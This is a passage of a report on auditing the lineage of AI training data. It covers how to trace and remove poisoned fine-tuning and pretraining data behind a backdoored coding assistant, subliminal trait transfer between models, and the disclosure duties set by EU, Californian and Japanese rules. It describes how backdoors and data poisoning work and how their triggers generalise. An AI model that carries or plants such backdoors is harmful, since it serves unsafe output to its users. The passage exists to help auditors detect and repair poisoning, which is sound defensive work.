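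The record therefore has to identify the repository, the version and the account that made the change. For Wikipedia, it must include the exact revision of each article. The auditor can then compare the text with versions from before and after the crawl. A sentence that was present only on the day of the crawl is suspicious. Data from paid suppliers needs the same records and checks, since an attacker could work for one of them.

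The company's employees are another trusted source. An employee who adds a file to the corpus may give a false origin for it, so the log of who added the file and when may be the best evidence.

### When the data looks harmless

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers test for this. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes starts to name the same animal as its favourite. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

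The effect is fragile. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small LoRA adapter. It also usually disappeared when the student had different standing instructions in testing than in training. Without such instructions, the student in the wolf test mentioned wolves in only 13% of answers. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect. Banerjee and Aarne add that the teacher and student must come from the same base model.

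Companies should still take it seriously, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. The original 2025 study also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

This case is hard to investigate because the data contains nothing to search for. The lists of numbers never mention wolves, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data. The best clue is the name of the generating model in the lineage record. The auditor can test that model for the trait and, if the model has it, quarantine every dataset it generated. Banerjee and Aarne recommend special care with text generated by the same model that the company is training.

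Access to the exact model that generated the data could also help a developer remove the effect. Nief and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that traced it to the tokens where the teacher and student make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect. To identify them, a developer needs the teacher as well as its output.

### Repairing the model and testing again

If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the company can usually afford to remove it and fine-tune again. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the attacks' success rates initially ranged from 17% to 89%. Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged reduced the rates to 3% or less, while removing the files that Poison Forensics flagged left them at 7% to 84%.

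If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the pretraining data, going back to a checkpoint from before the first one means repeating more than 99% of the training on average.

Repairs that take less compute are less reliable. Souly and colleagues trained on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, and the backdoor weakened at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of the model instead. Removing half of its attention heads or half of another type of layer cut the success rate of one kind of backdoor from about 21% to 10% or 7%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. With another kind of backdoor, deleting 90% of the model made the bad behaviour more common.

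While the company behind the coding assistant decides what to do, it could reduce the unsafe recommendations by adding a list of safer versions to every prompt, as Wang, Wu and colleagues did.

The final test should repeat the original prompts on the repaired model. If 300 independent answers contain no unsafe recommendation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below 1%. As with any removal test, the company should also compare the result with that of removing a random set of the same size, if it has the resources.

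300 clean answers are weak evidence against a backdoor if none of the prompts contained the trigger, so the auditor should also test prompts with the known trigger and variations on it. In one of the *ToxScreen* tests, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered a backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden.

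## Answering a regulatory audit

In a regulatory audit, unlike in a company's own investigation, the law determines the questions. Most current rules require a description of the training data at the level of datasets or websites. None of the rules in this table requires a company to prove that particular data caused a behaviour.

| Rule | What it requires | Level of detail | Record that would meet it | Applies from |
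|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A public summary | Large datasets and the largest websites | Source-level record | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Internal documentation, given to regulators on request | Datasets | Source-level record with filters and counts | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 and Annex IV | Data management and internal documentation for high-risk systems | Datasets | The same, plus labelling and checks for bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
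| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Logs of a high-risk system in use | No training data | Operating logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 17 | Erasure of a person's data | Every document that contains it | Document-level record and the text itself | 2018 |
| California's AB 2013 | A public summary | Datasets | Dataset-level record | 1 January 2026 |
| Japan's Principles Code | A public overview, and answers about particular web addresses | Single pages, on request | Document-level record | August 2026 (voluntary) |

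The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The language model behind the coding assistant falls under the general-purpose rules. The assistant itself usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The deadlines for general-purpose models did not change. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission has been able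 to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

### The EU's public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers have to fill in. The detail it requires depends on where the data came from:

- For websites that the developer crawled, it must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
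- For free public datasets, it must name each one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text. A general description is enough for the rest.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to say that such licences exist and whether they cover text, images or something else.
- For other private datasets, it must give names only if the public already knows about them.
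- For text written by other models, it must name any generating model that is on the market and describe the others.

If a company crawled 50 million websites, the number assumed in the earlier storage estimates, it would list the top 10%, or 5 million names. A small company would list 1,000, or one site in 50,000. The list also leaves out sites whose content the developer got through a public dataset. Most of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix came from Common Crawl, which could appear on this form as a single entry.

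Developers don't have to publish the proportions of their data mix. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If a company becomes the legal provider of a model by modifying someone else's, its summary covers only the data it added. The summary also doesn't have to cover documents that a system looks up while answering, unless the model is trained on them.

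An auditor with only the summary might therefore learn that the assistant's model trained on Common Crawl, but not whether the tutorial was in the final mix. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

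### Documentation for regulators

Regulators can ask for more information than the public sees. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, model providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt if their parameters are public, unless they pose what the act calls systemic risks. Exempt models still need a public summary.

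According to the text in Prighter's *Annex XI*, the documentation has to cover the "type and provenance of data", the methods of cleaning and filtering, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and selected the data. The text doesn't specify a level of detail, so a developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs on each dataset. However, a document-level record would make the counts easy to produce and check.

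The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists data practices that the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, has to follow. They cover the origin of the data, how the provider collected, labelled and cleaned it, and possible biases. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include the provenance of the training data and how the provider selected it. Attribution could help a provider find the training examples behind a bias, but Article 10 doesn't require that analysis.

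The Digital Omnibus also gives the AI Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. The Office can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, and order a company to keep any data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. An order to keep data can't recover what the company has already deleted, so developers who want to be able to answer later questions need to decide what to keep before training.

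### Traceprop and Article 26

*Traceprop*, the software that records gradients and sources together, can also export a compliance report. *Traceprop* describes this report as meeting the audit requirements of Article 26. The example report contains the source files and row numbers of some training data, the preprocessing steps, attribution scores, a list of erased rows, and a hash that identifies the model.

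Article 26 covers different records, the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically during use. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

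Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and a regulator asks about a decision made on 3 March. Traceprop's report could show which rows of a credit dataset trained the model, but not what the applicant submitted, what the system recommended or who reviewed it, so the report doesn't meet Article 26 on its own.

Adding the model hash from the lineage record to each log entry would show which model was running. The record's source files and preprocessing steps would fit the documentation required by Articles 10 and 11 of the EU AI Act, which is the provider's responsibility, not the deployer's. Even complete operating logs may be too narrow. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors miss failures in how people supervise an AI system or divide work with it.

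### One publisher's request

Suppose the publisher of a programming magazine asks the company behind the coding assistant whether it trained the model on the magazine's archive of 40,000 articles, on what terms, and whether it can remove them.

#### Did the model train on the archive?

The company first searches its corpus record by web address and finds 24,000 of the articles in the final training mix. It then searches by text and finds another 3,000, which the first search missed because deduplication had kept only the copies from sites that republished them. A full answer would also include how many times each article was repeated in the mix and a list of any exercises or summaries that another model wrote from the articles.

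The EU's public summary rules don't require the company to tell the publisher any of this, though the European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about websites missing from their published lists.

Japan's code deals with this situation more directly. *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the final version, which the government published on 25 August 2026. A rightsholder preparing legal action can give the address where a work appeared and ask whether the developer used material from there. A user whose AI-generated text or image closely resembles an existing work can ask a similar question. The code also calls for a public overview of the model's design and training methods, the kinds of data used and how the developer collected them.

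The code isn't binding. Developers can follow it or explain publicly why they don't, and the government planned to start publishing a list of those that accept it. The code also covers foreign companies that offer services in Japan. Brinsa points out that companies with clean records have the most reason to sign up, and that those with the most to hide can decline. A developer that signs up would need document-level records to answer well, including the addresses of discarded copies.

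A court can order a company to disclose more, but the disclosure may still be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a copyright case in which Meta named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge doubted that these were the only ones. The magazine's publisher could ask for an independent expert to search the corpus, and for a hash of the corpus published before training to show that it hasn't changed. Neither would rule out a second corpus that the company never mentioned.

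If the company has no usable record, a membership test on the publisher's whole archive might help. The publisher would need closely matched articles that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished ones from the same period.

#### On what terms?

For each article, the record should give the date of the crawl, any licence, and whether the page was free to read or behind a paywall. EU copyright law allows companies to copy text for data mining if they have lawful access to it, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Websites often reserve it in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may collect. The company needs a copy of that file from the day of the crawl, because it may have changed since.

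If some articles came from a public dataset, the company also needs to know what the dataset's creator did about such reservations. The EU summary form covers the measures that the developer and any dataset suppliers took, but only in general terms. The publisher wouldn't learn from it that an intermediary had licensed the publisher's archive to the company.

Countries also differ in how their laws treat the same facts. Brinsa reports that a Singapore government consultation paper says companies can't rely on the country's data analysis exception if they got around a paywall or broke a database's terms of use. Ignoring robots.txt doesn't by itself break an access rule there. Lineage can establish how a company got an article, but a court or regulator then has to decide whether that was lawful.

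#### Can the company remove it?

The company can delete the articles from its stored corpus and keep them out of future models. It has to block the text and near-copies of it as well as the publisher's address, because blocking only the address would leave the 3,000 republished articles in the corpus.

None of this changes the current model, whose parameters already reflect training on the articles. A filter could stop the assistant from reproducing long passages from the magazine, but it wouldn't change the parameters. Removing the articles' effect exactly would require replaying training without them, starting before the first one appeared. If the 27,000 articles are scattered through pretraining, that is almost the whole run.

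Whether the publisher can demand this depends on its contract with the company and on copyright law. An agreement worded only as "delete our data" could lead to a dispute, so the parties should specify whether deletion covers stored text, future models, the current model or all three.

### Erasure under the GDPR

The publisher can't use the GDPR to protect its articles, because that law covers information about people. An author or someone mentioned in an article may be able to use it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims.

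These requests can be harder to answer than the publisher's because a person's name may appear in thousands of documents from unrelated websites, and other people may share it. Document hashes don't help with this, so the company has to search the text and check the context to find the right documents. It can then use the lineage record to find which copies and training rows came from those documents, along with any text another model generated using them.

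Deleting the rows may not be enough here either, because the company may still be processing a person's data if people can extract that person's details from the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

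Approximate unlearning tries to remove the effect of data without retraining the model. *Traceprop* does this by changing the parameters in the direction that raises the model's loss on the erased rows. In its example report on an income dataset, the loss on those rows rises from 3.23 to 4.79, while accuracy on test data stays at about 84%.

A higher loss shows that the model has become worse at predicting the erased rows, but not that it behaves as if it had never seen them. A model retrained without those rows might have a loss of 3.5 or 6, and the example report gives no figure for how close the method came to matching a retrained model. The report marks the unlearning as approximate. The paper advises anyone with strict erasure duties to add a certified method such as SISA, the split-model approach described earlier, though SISA rarely suits a large language model.

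The report also includes a "certificate hash" for the erasure. The hash can help show that nobody has altered the report, but not that the rows no longer affect the model. The report would be more accurate if it stated separately which stored rows the company deleted, what it changed in the model, and how it tested the change.

Erasure can also conflict with the need to keep evidence. A regulator may want the company to preserve its original corpus, and an investigator looking for poisoned data would. If the law allows the company to keep a copy as evidence, the company should store it away from its training systems and limit who can read it. The lineage record needs similar care, since a list of addresses and deleted names can contain personal data.

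### What companies disclose in California

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before they release a system, or a substantial update to one, in California. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned the data, and when it collected the data. Developers can give sizes as ranges, and the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

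OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad categories. Neither summary is detailed enough to help the magazine publisher find an article or an auditor find the tutorial.

Will Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (October 2026) criticises the EU and Californian rules because the early disclosures are so vague that copyright holders can't tell whether a company used their work, and nobody can compare how different datasets might affect particular groups. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep the disclosures vague.

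Orr mainly objects that even a detailed list of contents wouldn't explain why a company chose them. Crawlers visit some pages before others, and research suggests that this ordering can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Employees then make many more decisions about filtering and labelling, often by trial and error. Documentation written afterwards presents all this as an orderly process, which makes the decisions harder to challenge.

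Recording decisions as people make them is part of the answer. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose includes approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them, so a regulator could see who decided to lower a quality cutoff and why. But Orr's argument applies less well to poisoning. Someone looking for a planted tutorial needs a detailed list of the data's contents, and a good explanation of the company's filtering policy wouldn't replace it.

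### xAI's case against the law

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block AB 2013. According to Popular AI, it makes three constitutional arguments:

- The law forces xAI to speak about how it builds its Grok models. A court should therefore apply strict scrutiny, a test that would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.
- The law is too vague for a company to know how much it has to disclose.
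- Forcing a company to reveal trade secrets takes its property without payment. Even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts review less strictly. It says the summaries help people compare AI systems and understand where biases might come from. The state also argues that a general description is enough to comply, and that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret that the law would expose. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the appeals court that public transparency is an important government interest.

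On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, so companies still had to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a decision wouldn't settle the constitutional questions.

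Both sides' arguments depend on how much detail the law requires. If a few broad categories are enough, the threat to trade secrets seems small, but so does the benefit to the public. A list of every website in the training data would be far more useful to both the magazine publisher and xAI's competitors.

### Access for outside evaluators

A company can also let outsiders inspect information it doesn't want to publish. Ojewale and colleagues note that external auditors have usually had little access to companies' internal processes and logs. Permission to test a finished model wouldn't be enough for a data audit, because an evaluator could reproduce the unsafe recommendation but couldn't search the training data for the tutorial.

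An agreement for data audits would need to name the corpus, the record of discarded documents and the training logs, and allow the evaluator to choose which searches to run.

### Secrecy, cost and checking

Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish a full record of training data, since the choice and proportions of data can affect how good a model is. A regulator can still read the record in confidence, so secrecy doesn't justify failing to keep one. The AI Act already requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the documentation they receive.

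Storage costs aren't much of an obstacle either. Storing the 18 terabytes of text and 3.5 terabytes of lineage estimated earlier for ten billion documents would cost about $5,650 a year at the cloud price Choe and colleagues used, $0.03 per terabyte-hour. Backups, staff and changes to the data pipeline would cost more. Cryptographic proofs of a whole pretraining run are still far too slow, so for now a regulator would have to rely on published hashes, inspections and reruns of selected parts.

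A lookup service would be a reasonable compromise for people like the magazine publisher. They could submit a web address or a passage and learn whether the company used it, when the company collected it and under what licence. A competitor could try to reconstruct the corpus by submitting millions of addresses, so the company might answer only people who can show that they control a website, for instance by placing a file on it.

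A regulator could check the service without publishing the corpus. It would choose 300 random documents from a corpus whose hash the company had published before training, and look up each one in the service. If the service found all 300, the regulator could be 95% confident that the service misses fewer than 1% of the documents in that corpus. To look for data that the company left out of the corpus, the regulator would still have to examine the training run.
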